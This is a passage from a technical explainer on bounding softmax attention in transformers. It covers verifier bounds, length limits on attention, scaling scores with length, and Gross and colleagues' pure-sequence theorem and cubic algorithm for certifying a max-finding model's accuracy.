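| The actual tokens A and B | −0.316 |

The true worst case is −0.316, when every free position holds B. If the direct path favours neither answer, the model is right on every sequence, but a bound of 0.564 can't prove it. A sequence would reach 0.564 only if every free position held the impossible token from earlier, with A's value of 2 and B's score of 1.

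A better treatment of softmax can't close this gap, because 0.564 is the exact maximum of s given the score ranges and the highest values. Finding that maximum is an optimisation problem over a box, the set of all scores within their ranges. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) solves a more general version, with an extra linear term. It considers three cases for each score (at its lowest, at its highest or somewhere between) and tries all 3^n combinations, about 3.5 billion for n = 20.

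Without the extra term, we can find the maximum much faster. Extra attention to a position raises the average s only if that position's value is above s. At the maximum, every position with a value above s therefore has its highest possible score, and every position with a value below s has its lowest. We don't know s in advance, but we can sort the positions by value and try each cut-off, which takes only n + 1 trials. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi build their verifier on this exact optimum.

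The four-position example from the start has the values 5, 2, −1 and −4 and the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. If each score can rise or fall by up to 1, the trials are:

| Positions with their highest score | s |
|---|---|
| None | −2.48 |
| 1 | −1.21 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.19 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.57 |
| All | −2.48 |

The maximum is −0.19, so the head favours the right answer for all scores in these ranges. The first and last rows agree because adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax weights.

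Score ranges are enough when the free tokens get little attention. In the running model, three numbers that are each at least three below the maximum together get at most about 7% of the attention. Even if each had a value of 43, they would add only 2.9 to s, while the maximum contributes −6.5 if it puts the right answer 7 ahead. If the other numbers can be just one below the maximum, they could add up to 20 by the same calculation, so we also need to know which value goes with which score.

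### Linear bounds on softmax

A verifier for a deep network needs more than a range for each attention weight. The scores, the values and the inputs to the next layer all depend on the same input, so they can rise and fall together. If the verifier replaces each weight with two constants, it loses this information. Liu and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to bound each quantity above and below by linear functions of the quantities before it and carry these functions through the layers to the output.

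Softmax is not linear, so the verifier has to bound it above and below with linear functions. Earlier verifiers bounded each exponential from above by a chord (a straight line between two points on the curve) and from below by a tangent, then did the same for the reciprocal. Each step adds some error. Wei and colleagues instead keep the bounds curved for as long as possible. One pair of their bounds still uses the exponentials and the reciprocal. Another pair comes from bounding the logarithm of the weight and converting back. If the verifier needs linear functions, they take a tangent plane once, at the end.

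To see the difference, take two positions, and let x be the second score minus the first. The first weight is 1/(1 + e^x). If x can lie anywhere from −2 to 2, the published formulas give these limits on the weight at x = 0, where it is actually 0.5:

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant range | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved, from exponentials and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
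| Curved, from the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The earlier linear upper bound is worse here than a constant, by a factor of ten or more in some of Wei and colleagues' tests on artificial data.

The better bounds certify many more inputs for some networks. Wei and colleagues tested three image classifiers with attention layers on 500 handwritten digits. For the largest classifier, with changes of up to 4/256 in each pixel, the earlier linear bounds certified 42.0% of the images and the best new ones certified 70.8%. For a transformer that classifies film reviews, the share of certified reviews rose only from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest perturbation and did not change at the smallest.

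Interpretability researchers now use this approach too. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses it to certify claims about transformers edited to remove or preserve a skill. The method is sound but may fail to certify a true claim. To measure how much it misses, the paper also reports the smallest perturbation at which a gradient-based attack breaks the claim. The true limit lies between the certified size and the size of that perturbation.

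For a one-layer head and a fixed query token, linear bounds can't narrow the overall range of a single weight, because that range is already exact. They also don't solve the problem of A and B. A linear bound on softmax holds for every score between 0 and 1, including 0.5, which no token has. The verifier multiplies the weights by the values only afterwards, when it no longer has a record of which token produced which score. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that a tighter certificate has to use information from before this point, such as correlations between scores or the link between scores and values. The lists a, b, v and w supply that link.

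### How length limits attention

Score ranges also limit how much attention any position can get in a long sequence. Suppose all n scores lie within a spread D, so that the highest exceeds the lowest by at most D. Then every other position has an exponential weight of at least e^(−D) times that of position j, and:

p_j ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−D)) = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

The limit is reached when one position scores D above all the others. In the running model, one step between neighbouring numbers gives D ≈ 1.236. With that D, if the maximum appears once and every other position holds the second-largest number, the maximum's share of the attention falls from the 53% we found for n = 4 to 15% at n = 20.

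To give one position 90% of the attention, a head's scores must have a spread of at least ln(9(n − 1)), which is 3.3 for 4 positions, 5.1 for 20, 9.1 for 1,000 and 13.7 for 100,000. The required spread grows slowly, so a trained model can still put most of its attention on one position in quite long inputs if its scores vary enough.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, by Petar Veličković and colleagues, reports the spread in two of Google's open language models, Gemma 2B and 7B, when processing a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, the spread ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 and averaged 5.7. At that length, a head with the average spread can give any one token at most 7% of its attention, while a head with the largest spread can give one token up to 99.8%.

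The spread can also give an uninformative bound. In the running model, the scores of the smallest and largest numbers differ by about 78, so the formula allows a weight of almost exactly 1 at any practical sequence length. A useful bound has to depend instead on the gap between a score and the competing scores closest to it.

### What the limit implies for transformers

The same inequality bounds the effect of changing one token. If R is the difference between the largest and smallest values, a token with weight p moves s by at most pR from the average of the others. Replacing that token therefore changes s by at most 2R e^D/(e^D + n − 1), a bound that shrinks roughly as 1/n.

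Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, extended this to transformers with several layers. If every score lies between −A and A, the spread is at most 2A and no weight exceeds e^(2A)/(n − 1). Hahn then argues layer by layer that changing one token may change the vector at its own position a lot, but affects every other position only through an attention weight of order 1/n. After a fixed number of layers, the change in the final vector at the last position is of order 1/n, if the changed token is at another position.

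Some tasks need much more sensitivity than that. PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the answer. Hahn proved that, as the strings get longer, a transformer's predictions on a version of this task become no better than chance, as measured by cross-entropy. For correctly nested round and square brackets, the transformer's cross-entropy stays a fixed distance above the best possible. The proof assumes that the weights and the number of layers don't grow with n, and that there is a limit to how much the functions between attention layers can magnify small differences. It doesn't cover layer normalization, which can magnify them. Hahn also notes that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that is right on every string up to that length.

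The 1/n bound is too pessimistic for some tasks. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) points out that the bound makes it look difficult even to report the first bit, which transformers easily learn to do. At any fixed length, large enough weights give that bit nearly all the attention. Layer normalization makes even PARITY possible in principle, because dividing by a very small spread turns tiny differences into large ones.

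Hahn and Rofin argue that PARITY is difficult for transformers because any solution must be fragile. A function's average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change its answer, averaged over all inputs. On n-bit strings, it is n for PARITY and 1 for reporting the first bit. They prove that a transformer with high average sensitivity needs large weights or a large magnifying effect from layer normalization, and that on long inputs even tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its output. In their experiments with transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the effect of small weight changes grew steadily with length for PARITY and was orders of magnitude smaller for the three less sensitive functions they tried.

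A bound on sensitivity that holds for every input has to grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's query and key matrices. Hahn and Rofin show in an intermediate result that log n can replace this exponential factor for all but a fraction H/n² of inputs, where H is the number of heads. Rare inputs can therefore make a bound over all sequences far larger than one for typical sequences.

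Veličković and colleagues prove that attention weights shrink as the sequence gets longer when the vocabulary is finite. They first derive the bound on scores that Hahn's argument depends on. A finite set of embeddings fits inside a closed, bounded region. Continuous feed-forward layers map such a region to another one, and attention only averages points within it. The scores in every layer therefore stay within fixed limits, however long the sequence is. The proof assumes that softmax has a fixed temperature (a number that divides all the scores).

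They also trained a small network with one attention head to report the class of the largest item in a list, a task much like the running model's. The training lists had at most 16 items, and there were ten classes.

| Items in the list | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

By the last row, the network is barely better than guessing. However, item sizes came from a continuous range, so longer lists also contained items closer in size. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the longer lists and the smaller gaps.

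A corollary in the same paper shows that this kind of one-head network must make an error on some long enough list. Suppose one list has a large item and n − 1 copies of a smaller one, and another has n copies of the smaller one. Once the large item's weight falls below the computer's rounding precision ε, the network gives both lists the same answer, so it is wrong on at least one. This happens by the time n exceeds e^D/ε. With a spread D of 1.236 and bfloat16, a common low-precision format with ε of about 0.008, that is roughly 440 items. The network may fail on much shorter lists, since this is only the length at which rounding guarantees an error.

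Language models have a direct path that keeps the last token's embedding, so the argument needs a different pair of sequences. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. The direct path contributes the same vector to both, so any difference between the final vectors must come from attention. Barbero et al. prove that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if the token vectors are bounded and the effect of position fades to zero with distance. The result does not extend to every pair of sequences. They show that the attention weights for the alternating scores 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … remain different at any length.

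In Gemma 7B, the difference between the final vectors for two strings of ones, with lengths one digit apart, shrank nearly to the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. A hint to check carefully helped a lot, so the information about the last digit had not vanished entirely.

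### Scaling the scores with length

All these results assume that the scores stay within limits that don't depend on n. Several researchers have responded by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes the factor s ln n, where s is a number that each head learns (not the head contribution). If one token scores D above all the others, its weight becomes:

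n^(sD) / (n^(sD) + n − 1)

As n grows, this tends to 1 if sD is above 1 and to 0 if sD is below 1. For D = 1.236:

| n | No scaling | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

Models trained with this factor from the start handled longer inputs better, and swapping it into already trained models gave a smaller improvement. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports a separate test of whether models could retrieve a passkey from a long text. The factor helped with almost every position encoding tried, but the choice of encoding still mattered.

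*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that log n is the critical growth rate for the factor in a simplified model. If the factor grows more slowly than log n, all the tokens' vectors collapse to one direction, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself. The result helps explain the logarithmic factors in Qwen, a family of language models, and in YaRN, a method for extending the input length of trained models.

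The required rate can differ from log n. According to Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, it depends on how many rivals lie within each distance of the top score, which explains why earlier analyses arrived at rates from (log n)^(1/2) to (log n)². The formula above suggests a reason, since the factor times the rivals' distance from the top must be around log n to outweigh about n of them. A factor of log n is enough if that distance stays fixed, but the factor has to be (log n)² if the distance shrinks like 1/log n.

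Other proposals set the sharpness according to content. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes Selective Attention, in which a small network computes the temperature for each query. Veličković and colleagues adjust the temperature according to how spread out the weights are. In their test, this raised accuracy at 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%, though they call it an ad hoc fix. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, and combines it with learned scaling.

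PARITY remains hard despite this. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it can give large weight to a few tokens but not to all n at once. Hahn and Rofin prove that log n scaling in the input layer doesn't remove the fragility of highly sensitive transformers. Writing out intermediate steps helps, because each step then depends on only a few tokens.

For a bound at a fixed length, the factor is a known number that multiplies every a and b, so the range formulas still apply. The factor can also make a loose bound good enough. If we double all the scores in the head with A and B, the true worst case with 20 free positions falls from −0.316 to −1.97. The bound from separate ranges falls from 0.564 to −1.24, so it now proves that the head favours the right answer on every sequence. Doubling the scores works here because the right token has the highest score. If a harmful token scored higher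 than the right one, sharper attention would favour the harmful token.

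## Which tokens make the worst sequence?

Using only score ranges loses the link between each token's score and its value, and checking every way to fill the free positions takes far too long. Gross and colleagues avoid both problems with a theorem about pure sequences, in which all the free positions hold the same token.

Suppose the tokens at some positions are fixed, and each free position can hold any token from a set S. The theorem is that, with the position values w left out, pure sequences attain both the largest and the smallest possible head contribution s.

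Suppose the running model's query position holds the maximum, 40, and the other three positions hold smaller numbers. There are 40³ = 64,000 ways to fill those three positions, but only 40 of these sequences are pure. With 20 positions instead of four, there are about 2.7 × 10^30 ways to fill the other 19, and still only 40 pure sequences.

### Mixed sequences lie between pure ones

Suppose two free positions, i and j, hold different tokens, x and y. A lemma in the proof is that s lies between its value when both positions hold x and its value when both hold y, with the rest of the sequence unchanged.

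To prove it, let D be the total exponential weight of all the other positions, and let C be the sum of their values times their exponential weights. Write X for e^(a_x) and Y for e^(a_y). If we replace y with x, subtract the old s from the new one and multiply through by the denominators, the change in s has the same sign as:

D(v_x X − v_y Y) − C(X − Y) + (e^(b_i) + e^(b_j))(v_x − v_y)XY

Swapping the names x and y reverses the sign of every term. So if replacing y with x raises s, replacing x with y lowers it, and the mixed sequence has a value of s in the middle.

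There is also a more intuitive argument. In the made-up head with tokens A and B, replacing an A with a B had the same effect as adding a token with a value of 0.418. Adding a token pulls an average towards that token's value but never past it, so each further replacement pulls s in the same direction as the one before. The values of s for that head show this:

| Free positions | All A | Half A, half B | All B |
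|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.44 | −6.23 | −5.34 |
| 20 | −1.24 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

There are finitely many sequences, so a worst one exists. Suppose it contains both x and y in its free positions. Replacing an x with a y and replacing a y with an x would change s in opposite directions. Neither can raise s, since the sequence is already the worst, so neither can change it. We can therefore turn every y into an x, one at a time, without changing s. Doing the same with any other tokens leaves a pure sequence that is just as bad. Gross and colleagues write that the extreme sequences "must be pure", which is true except when a mixed sequence ties with the worst pure one.

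### Ranking the pure sequences

To find the worst pure sequence, we need three totals. Let d be the total exponential weight of the fixed positions, c the sum of their values times their exponential weights, and f the sum of e^b over the free positions. If every free position holds x, then:

s_x = (c + f v_x X) / (d + f X)

Subtracting s_y and clearing the positive denominators gives the comparison rule. Token x is worse than token y exactly when this is positive:

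d(v_x X − v_y Y) − c(X − Y) + f(v_x − v_y)XY

If we write r for c/d, the average value over the fixed positions alone, the rule becomes:

d[(v_x − r)X − (v_y − r)Y] + f(v_x − v_y)XY

The square bracket compares how strongly a single copy of each token would pull the average away from r, which depends on both value and attention. The last term depends on which token has the higher value, and it grows with the number of free positions, so the token with the highest value is always the worst in a long enough sequence.

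For A and B, the fixed position has d = 7.389 and r = −10, and f is the number of free positions, n. The rule gives 7.389 × (12 − 29.90) + 2.718n, or −132.27 + 2.718n. This first becomes positive at n = 49, the same crossover as in the earlier table of s.

The rule as stated in the theorem has an extra factor of e^(a_x + a_y) in the last term, but the final line of the proof has the correct form. With the extra factor, A would appear to overtake B at 18 free positions instead of 49. For 28 to 36 free positions, we would then check only A, find that s is negative, and miss that filling the free positions with B makes s positive. The error doesn't affect the published accuracies, because the program tries each candidate token in turn and never uses the rule.

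The rule compares actual values of s, so it puts all the tokens in a single order from least to most harmful. The *Compact Proofs* slides (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describe this as sorting the tokens by a combined score. If the model succeeds when one token fills all the free positions, it also succeeds when any mixture of less harmful tokens fills them. The order can change with the fixed tokens and the number of free positions, so we have to work it out again for each combination.

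For the running model, this replaces 16,777,216 sequences with a number of cases that grows as the cube of the vocabulary size. Gross gives the number as 1,048,576 (4 × 64³) in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Testing one level at a time

The head contribution is a ratio of two sums, and there is a standard method for maximising ratios, which Dinkelbach (1967), in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, built on an earlier theorem by Jagannathan. Instead of asking for the largest ratio, we pick a level L and ask whether the ratio can reach it. Gross and colleagues don't take this route, but it gives a second proof of their theorem in five steps:

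1. The denominator of s is positive. So s is at least L exactly when the sum of (v − L)e^(a+b) over all positions is at least zero.
2. Some sequence therefore reaches L exactly when the largest possible value of this sum, which we call H(L), is at least zero.
3. Each term of the sum depends on the token at one position only. We can therefore get the largest sum by choosing the best token for each free position separately.
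4. At free position i, the term is e^(b_i) times (v − L)e^a. The factor e^(b_i) is positive and is the same for every token, so the token with the largest (v − L)e^a is best at every free position.
5. Now let L be the worst-case s. Some sequence reaches it, so H(L) is at least zero. H(L) can't be above zero, or some sequence would have an even larger s. So H(L) is exactly zero, and the pure sequence from step 4 has a sum of zero, which means that its s equals L.

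The same argument with the smallest sum proves the theorem for the smallest s.

This also resolves the difficulty that the positions interact through s, which we don't know in advance. We can guess s, find the best token for that guess, calculate the s which that token really gives, and use the result as the next guess. With 100 free positions and a first guess of −10, the head with A and B gives:

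| Level L | (v − L)e^a for A | (v − L)e^a for B | Best token | s with that token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 12 | 29.9 | B | 0.709 |
| 0.709 | 1.29 | 0.79 | A | 1.174 |
| 1.174 | 0.83 | −0.47 | A | 1.174 |

The first row has the same error as copying the worst single token into every position, and the second row does not. The level no longer changes in the third row, so 1.174 is the worst case.

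The procedure can't return a wrong answer. Each sequence's sum falls in a straight line as L rises, so H, the highest of these lines at each L, also falls and crosses zero only once. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) gives the general result that the best ratio is the unique root of a strictly monotonic function. According to *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm*, the method converges superlinearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a larger factor each round, so few rounds are usually necessary.

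Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, use the method on a statistical problem with a similar structure, finding the k data points whose removal changes a regression coefficient the most. Removing a point changes both the numerator and the denominator of a ratio, so the effects of several removals don't add, just as the effects of several tokens on s don't. Trying every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. At a fixed level, however, each point has its own score, and the best set is the k points with the highest scores. They prove that the search reaches an exact optimum after finitely many rounds.

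The level test can also rule out a token for every choice of fixed tokens and every number of free positions. For each token, (v − L)e^a is a straight line in L with slope −e^a. If at every L some other token's line is higher, the token can never be the worst. For example, suppose we add a token C with v = 1.4 and a = 0.2 to the head. C has a higher value than B and a higher score than A, so neither A nor B exceeds it in both. But B's line is above C's at every level below 0.67, and A's is above C's at every level above −1.31. Together these ranges cover every level, so C is never the worst.

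### Scores that do not split

Only step 4 uses the form a + b. Without that form, we can still choose the best token for each position separately, but it may differ from position to position. We need a table of the score z and value v of every token at every position. For a given L, we find the largest (v − L)e^z at each position, which takes about nV steps, and add up these largest values. The test is still exact, so it finds the true worst case for one head and one wrong answer, although the worst sequence need not be pure.

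We can therefore still compute the exact worst case quickly for a one-layer model with rotary position encoding, even though the pure-sequence theorem no longer applies. The same is true when layer normalization comes before the head.

The test can also include the position values w that the theorem leaves out. If the head with A and B has 48 free positions, with w equal to +0.1 at half of them and −0.1 at the other half, pure sequences still give an s of at most 0.410. The worst case is 0.450, reached by putting B where w is +0.1 and A where w is −0.1. Adding w at a position has the same effect as lowering the level by w there, and which of A and B is worse switches at a level of 0.418, so even small differences in w can make the worst sequence a mixed one.

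The model ranks the right answer m above a wrong answer r as long as s stays below EU(q, m) − EU(q, r), the amount by which the direct path favours m. We can therefore prove this ranking with one test at that level, without finding the worst case itself. If H is negative there, no sequence with this query token and maximum makes the model rank r above m.

The maximum must appear somewhere in the sequence, but we first choose the best tokens without that requirement. If the maximum is not among them and is not the query token, we put it at the free position where it lowers the sum the least.

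The running model has 131,040 combinations of query token, maximum and wrong answer. Testing them all requires looking up at most 25 million table entries, while checking every sequence against every wrong answer would require about 4 billion. With 20 positions, the tests need at most 159 million entries and cover all 2^120 sequences. A failed test shows only that at least one sequence in the group goes wrong or ties, so to certify a share of all sequences, we also have to count the safe ones.

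### Limits of the theorem

The theorem applies to one logit difference at a time. The values v depend on the wrong answer, so the worst token for one wrong answer may be harmless for another. Applying the theorem to each wrong answer in turn shows that if the model is right on every pure sequence with tokens from S, it is right on every mixture of those tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore choose S to be the largest set of tokens for which they can guarantee correct answers.

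Checking every wrong answer separately takes a lot of computation. In Filan's interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes first setting a budget for the proof, such as the cube of the vocabulary size, and then choosing which cases to separate. With that budget, he can separate cases by query token, maximum and largest other token, or by query token, maximum and output token. Separating by all four would give up to 64^4 combinations, as many as there are four-token sequences. The published proof therefore pessimizes by counting each token's effect on whichever wrong answer it helps most, even if these answers differ within a sequence. The theorem still applies because it holds for any lists of numbers a and v, so the values need not all belong to the same wrong answer.

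The query token must also stay fixed, so we have to repeat the argument for each of the 64 query tokens.

Finally, each free position must be able to hold any token in S, independently of the others. If the input could not contain the same number twice, most pure sequences would be impossible, and a bound based on them would be sound but possibly loose. The level test can often handle such rules. With scores of the form a + b and no position values, we would sort the tokens by (v − L)e^a and put the best token at the position with the largest b, the second best at the next largest, and so on. More generally, *An Accelerated Newton-Dinkelbach Method and its Application to Two Variables Per Inequality* (2020) describes how to maximise a ratio over a restricted set by maximising a series of plain sums over the same set. So the test is fast whenever we can find the largest sum quickly. With several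 heads, s becomes a sum of ratios with different denominators, and a single level no longer separates the positions.

### What "convexity" means here

In the theorem's title, Gross and colleagues describe softmax as "convex over token counts", and Gross calls the whole proof "Convexity of Softmax". Neither phrase is literally true. An attention weight, as a function of its own score, follows an S-shaped curve that bends upwards and then downwards. Nor is s a convex function of the number of Bs, since a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. With 20 free positions, the half-and-half sequence has an s of −0.60, which is above the midpoint of −0.78 between all A and all B. With 100 free positions, its s is 0.84, which is below the midpoint of 0.94.

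In both cases, s stays between its two end values, as does any ratio of two linear functions whose denominator stays positive. To see how this leads to pure sequences, suppose we divide f among the tokens in any proportions, including ones that no real sequence can produce. With three possible tokens, the proportions form a triangle with one pure sequence at each corner. All the points where s is below a given level lie on one side of a straight line. If the three corners are on that side, the whole triangle is too.

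The set of mixtures on which the model prefers the right answer is therefore convex in the ordinary sense. According to code comments in Gross and colleagues' slides, if the model is right with x in the free positions and also right with y there, it is right with any combination of the two, and the argument extends to three tokens by induction.

The set on which the model is wrong need not be convex. Suppose there are two wrong answers and three positions that get equal attention. One position is fixed and has a value of 0 for both wrong answers, and the other two can each hold token x or token y. Token x has a value of 3 for the first wrong answer and −1 for the second, and token y has the reverse. The direct path favours the right answer by 1. With two copies of x, the first wrong answer wins by 1, and with two copies of y, the second wins by 1. With one of each, both wrong answers lose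 by 1/3. To prove that a model fails on every mixture, we would have to find a single wrong answer that beats the right one on all the pure sequences.

The quantity s is also "convex" in the sense borrowed from optimisation, where a case that no small change can make worse is the worst overall. Gross and colleagues note that their original problem lacks this property, but s has it for a single wrong answer and a free choice of token at each position. If no change to a single token raises s, every position already has its best token at the level L = s, so H(L) is zero and s is at its maximum. A search that changes one token at a time, as long as s rises, therefore can't get stuck before reaching the worst case.

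However, the search must be able to undo its earlier choices. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five data points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. A procedure that starts with that point and only adds others never finds the most influential set of three.

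## How are position effects bounded, and what accuracy does the full bound certify?

The pure-sequence theorem leaves out the position values w and takes the positions of the fixed tokens as given, but a bound over every sequence has to allow for both. Gross and colleagues add a simple worst case for w, which slightly lowers the accuracy they can prove, and show that only two orders of the tokens need checking to cover the position scores b. Together with the pure-sequence theorem, these steps prove that the running model is right on about 95.3% of its 16.8 million inputs, averaged over the 151 copies.

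### Position values

Let s be the head contribution without the position values and s′ the head contribution with them. The attention weights are the same in both, because w has no effect on the scores. Subtracting one from the other therefore gives:

s′ − s = p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + … + p_n w_n

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the position values, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them:

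min w ≤ s′ − s ≤ max w

This is Theorem 6 in Gross et al. It holds for every sequence, so we can find the largest possible s and then add max w. This calculates the token part with real attention weights and the position part as if the head put all its attention on the worst position, a combination that usually no real sequence produces.

The bound is tight if the position with the largest w gets nearly all the attention in the worst sequence, and loose if the attention is spread out. The position part of each embedding has its average removed, so the position values w sum to zero. They therefore contribute nothing to a head that attends equally to every position, but the bound still adds max w. For the head with tokens A and B, 48 free positions and position values of +0.1 and −0.1, the true worst case was 0.450, while the bound, which adds 0.1 to the worst case without w, gives 0.510.

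The overestimate is at most max w − min w, which is tiny in the running model. Gross and colleagues mention a finer version that would bound how much attention each position can get, given the fixed tokens, but they thought the effect was too small to justify the extra work. A head that pushed the logits in very different directions at different positions would need something like it.

### Which order is worst

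Position scores are harder to handle because they change the attention weights. Suppose we know which tokens are in the sequence but not their order, except that the query token is last.

Say token x is at position i and token y is at position j, and we swap them. We can use the level test from the previous section to see whether s goes up. At the current value of s, the terms (v − s)e^(a+b) add up to zero. The swap raises s exactly when it makes this sum positive, and it changes the sum by:

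[(v_x − s)e^(a_x) − (v_y − s)e^(a_y)] × (e^(b_j) − e^(b_i))

The term in square brackets compares how harmful the two tokens are at the current s. The other factor is positive if x moves to a position with a higher score. So moving the more harmful token to the position that gets more attention makes things worse. Gross and colleagues prove an equivalent rule as Lemma 3.

If the two tokens have the same score a, the swap doesn't change the weight of any other position, so the bracket has the same sign as v_x − v_y. If their scores differ, the swap also changes the weights of all the other positions, and the sign depends on s.

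We can see this with A and B again. A is more harmful when s is above 0.418, and B is more harmful when s is below it. Suppose half the free positions have b = 0.5 and hold one of the two tokens, and the other half have b = −0.5 and hold the other:

| Free positions | s, with B where b is high | s, with A where b is high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.47 | −6.45 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.01 |

The worst order differs between the two rows, so we can't choose an order until we know roughly what s is. But we can narrow the choice to very few orders.

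We sort the positions by b, leaving out the query position. Suppose a token y sits between two copies of x in this order. Swapping y with the lower copy and swapping it with the higher copy change s in opposite directions, because the bracket has the same sign in both cases while the difference in e^b has opposite signs. So either one of the swaps raises s, which means the order wasn't the worst, or neither changes s, and we can move the copies of x together without changing s.

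Theorem 4 follows: some worst order has all copies of each token next to each other when the positions are sorted by b. For example, take three free positions with b equal to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and fill them with two As and one B:

| Tokens, from lowest b to highest | s |
|---|---|
| B, A, A | −5.73 |
| A, B, A | −5.39 |
| A, A, B | −4.91 |

The order with B in the middle is never the worst or the best.

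In the running model, a pure sequence has at most two different tokens outside the query position, the maximum and one smaller number. We only need to check two orders, one with the copies of the smaller number in the positions with the highest b and one with them in the positions with the lowest. With 20 positions and nine copies of the smaller number, these are two of 92,378 possible orders for the 19 tokens before the query.

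If the query token is one of the two tokens, the average s lies between their values. The token with the higher value is then always the harmful one, so the values alone determine the order. The program checks both orders anyway.

### Why the position values have to come out first

It would be tighter to keep w inside the ratio and look for the worst order of everything at once. But then the effect of a swap has an extra term:

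(e^(a_x) − e^(a_y)) × (w_j e^(b_j) − w_i e^(b_i))

The sign of this term depends on both w and b, so swaps in opposite directions along the sorted positions can both lower s. Gross and colleagues note that the proof of Theorem 4 fails here because a good position value can make up for a bad token value.

The theorem also becomes false. In the example with two As and one B, if w is 4 at the middle position and 0 at the others, the head contribution is −5.39 for BAA, −4.51 for ABA and −4.61 for AAB. The worst order is ABA, which separates the two As, so a program that checked only the other two orders would miss it.

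Taking w out of the ratio avoids this. A large enough w could then no longer make the final bound wrong, though it could still make it too loose to use.

### The cubic algorithm

The algorithm groups sequences by the right answer m, the query token q, which is no larger than m, and the number c of the other n − 1 positions that hold a token smaller than m. The remaining positions hold m itself. If q is smaller than m, at least one other position must hold m, so c is at most n − 2. If q equals m, c can be as high as n − 1.

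These groups cover every sequence exactly once. For each group with c above zero, the algorithm does the following:

1. Take each number t smaller than m in turn, and imagine that all c positions hold t.
2. Calculate the attention weights for both orders, with the copies of t at the highest b and at the lowest b.
3. For each order, add up the attention-weighted values, with the worst position value included, and add the worst effect of the direct path.
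4. If both totals are negative, t passes.
5. If u numbers pass, add C(n − 1, c) × u^c to the count of certified sequences.

C(n − 1, c) is the number of ways to choose c positions out of n − 1. After the last group, the algorithm divides the count by V^n to get the certified accuracy.

Step 5 is sound for any sequence in the group whose smaller numbers all passed. By the pure-sequence theorem, its head contribution is no worse than if its copies of m stayed in place and a single passing number filled all c positions. By Theorem 4, that pure sequence is no worse than one of the two orders we checked. Both orders gave a negative total, so the model is right on the original sequence.

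For example, suppose n = 4, the maximum is 10, c = 2, and eight of the ten smaller numbers (0 to 9) pass. There are three ways to choose the two positions that hold smaller numbers and 8² = 64 ways to fill them with passing numbers, so the algorithm certifies 3 × 64 = 192 of the group's 3 × 10² = 300 sequences.

Of the other 108 sequences, 12 have failing numbers in both positions and 96 combine a failing number with a passing one. The head contributions of these 96 lie between those of two pure sequences, one good and one possibly bad, so the model may well be right on many of them, but the algorithm certifies none. Checking each pair of numbers separately would certify some, but there are about as many combinations of q, m and two other numbers as there are sequences of length four.

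If c = 0, the sequence contains only q and m. The paper's algorithm checks this one sequence against each wrong answer separately and counts it if it passes. The PyTorch code in the slides by Gross and colleagues skips this check and counts all 2,080 such sequences as right, which could overstate the accuracy by at most 0.012 percentage points.

### Separate wrong answers

Step 3 uses the shortcut mentioned earlier, which counts each token towards whichever wrong answer it helps most. The worst wrong answer for the direct path is also chosen separately.

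Suppose the maximum gets 70% of the attention and a smaller number gets 30%, and there are two wrong answers:

| Token | Weight | Value for wrong answer 1 | Value for wrong answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.7 | −7 | −20 |
| Smaller number | 0.3 | −5 | 20 |

The head contribution is −6.4 for wrong answer 1 and −8 for wrong answer 2, so the head favours the right answer. But the shortcut gives +1.1 because it combines the −7 from one column with the 20 from the other. If the direct path has no effect, +1.1 fails the test.

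The shortcut reduces computation because, once m is fixed, the worst wrong answer for a token doesn't depend on the query token or on c. The program can therefore find it once and reuse it in every group. The program adds the largest position value for each wrong answer before choosing the worst one. Choosing separately for w and v would make the bound even looser.

### What the algorithm costs

There are at most V² pairs of q and m, n values of c and V candidates for t, so there are at most V³n tests. Each test requires the attention weights of n positions, so the total computation grows as V³n². Building the tables and finding the worst wrong answers does not increase this growth rate.

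Most combinations are impossible, because q can't exceed m and t must be less than m. For n = 4 and V = 64, the algorithm makes 178,816 tests, including those for c = 0. For n = 20, it makes about 1.6 million.

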